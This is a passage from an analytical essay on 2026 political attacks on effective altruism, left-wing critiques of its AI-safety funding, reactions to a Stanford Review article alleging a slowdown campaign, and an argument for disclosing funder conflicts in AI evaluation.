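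The earlier critics had cited grants and job titles as evidence. The officials' quoted remarks contain no evidence about money, letters or legislation, so there is little in them to check. The officials added the government's authority to the accusation and suggested that the movement is un-American. EA organisations do not appear to have answered the slogan publicly.

Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The quotation is undated and probably comes from Hegseth's earlier dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. Common Dreams reported that during that dispute Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to the models for every lawful purpose and mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He ordered his department to designate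 Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

That quarrel was about military uses of AI, not the pace of its development. On 28 August Fortune carried an Associated Press report that a judge had found the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic illegal. The slogan appeared 17 days after that report. The department therefore had a recent grievance against the best-known company with ties to the movement, which could explain its hostility without any theory about a slowdown campaign.

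Forlini's broader explanation is that the administration feared regulation would help China and a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. In this account, attacking an unfamiliar and mostly left-leaning movement was a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before Congress acted on it. Like Wang's explanation, this is an inference about motive and deserves the same caution. It has one advantage, because the officials worked for the same government and posted similar messages in the same week, so nobody has to guess whether they were connected.

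### Critics who see the opposite problem

The administration's attack prompted several writers on the left to criticise effective altruism for other reasons. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses are "far worse" than the doomerism Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. If so, the people who own the AI industry subscribe to effective altruism, which makes it an unlikely source of opposition to the industry.

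*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) went further and compared AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. On this theory, people who warn about extinction help the industry whether they mean to or not.

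The most detailed version of the left's case is Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Jacobin argues that much of the money circulates among effective altruists through fellowships, conferences and think tanks, and that the technical research it funds has made AI models more capable without making them safe. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made the models more useful as products.

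Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails two of effective altruists' own criteria for choosing problems, which are supposed to be important, neglected and tractable. The magazine considers AI safety intractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for it, and no longer neglected because Anthropic has opened its share offering at a value of around $1.5 trillion. The second argument is weak because market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a company could be worth that much while spending very little on safety.

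The share offering worries people with otherwise different politics. Torres expects it to bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Pirate Wires (2026) predicted in August that listings by the big AI companies would release well over $100 billion that shareholders had pledged to philanthropy. It accuses the movement of asking Americans to care less about America. Williams, who thinks the movement is too close to the industry to stop it, wants "humanists" to lead instead.

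These critics and Wang agree about who knows whom and who pays whom, but they give incompatible accounts of what the ties are for. Wang describes a movement with the unity and will to impose a slowdown on the labs, while critics on the left describe one that staffs the labs, holds shares in them and pays for research they can use. A mandatory slowdown would reduce the value of those shares, so anyone who holds Wang's view has to explain why the movement as a whole would campaign for one.

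Each description could still fit some effective altruists. Kokotajlo's group published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, while others in the movement took jobs at Anthropic. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has complained that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence by doing so. Dario Amodei, whom Torres counts among the first effective altruists, fits both descriptions. He runs a company that is racing to build more capable models, and he signed a letter asking for the means to slow them down.

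Even if 99% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on long-term risks went to research that helps the labs, the remaining $4.9 million would be enough to organise an open letter many times over. Jacobin's totals therefore can't rule out the campaign that Wang alleges. A researcher could learn more by sorting the recipients of the 2025 grants, listed in the public database that the magazine used, by whether they support a slowdown, oppose one or take no position.

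### The reception of Wang's article

Others had published parts of Wang's story before the Stanford Review did. Pirate Wires linked the lab employees' letter to the movement's coming wealth, and described the signatories as asking the White House to "please slow their respective companies down", the same misreading that Wang later made. Goertzel called Coxon's resignation part of an organised media strategy. Wang added the two House bills and the careers of Guidelight's leaders, and described everything as a single "premeditated effort".

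A news search found no outlet that had repeated Wang's article, and no reply or correction. The lack of attention doesn't count for or against the allegation, since a student newspaper can easily go unnoticed and the subject had been in the national press for weeks. The Review has publicly revised an investigation before, so it could still correct the claim about why Lieu drafted his bill.

### The case for disclosure

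Critics of the movement are right that the people who fund AI safety work, carry it out and campaign on it overlap a good deal. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. This connection is relevant to judging the investigation, but it doesn't show that the investigation was biased.

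The share offerings will make such conflicts larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $20 million to a group that evaluates the company's models. If a harsh evaluation lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million, five times its grant. It would have a reason to prefer lenient evaluators. But many of these donors give because they are afraid of AI, and they might prefer alarming results. Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators face pressure, or in which direction, unless they know about both the grant and the shares.

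Public filings often don't reveal this much. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax records, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon. About $17.7 million of that (59%) came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give money to a sponsoring charity and later recommend where it should go, but the tax records name only the sponsor. Unless Horizon or the donors say more, outsiders can't tell how much of the $17.7 million came from effective altruists, people at AI companies or neither.

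When NBC News's Tarbell fellow reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, the network disclosed in the story that the institute helps to fund Tarbell. Readers could then judge the reporting with that in mind. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* could have made a similar disclosure by listing the main funders of Guidelight and Encode beside the two names on the letter's website.

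The same standard should apply to the movement's opponents. Sacks's investments and his super PAC are relevant to his opinion of AI regulation, and so are the AI companies and investors behind Leading the Future. The Stanford Review should mention Thiel's donations when it investigates the politics of technology.

Encode published a list of its supporters, and Wang used it as evidence against the group. Wang would have had less to write about if Encode had kept its donors private. If critics treat a published donor list as a sign of a plot, other groups will have good reason not to publish theirs.
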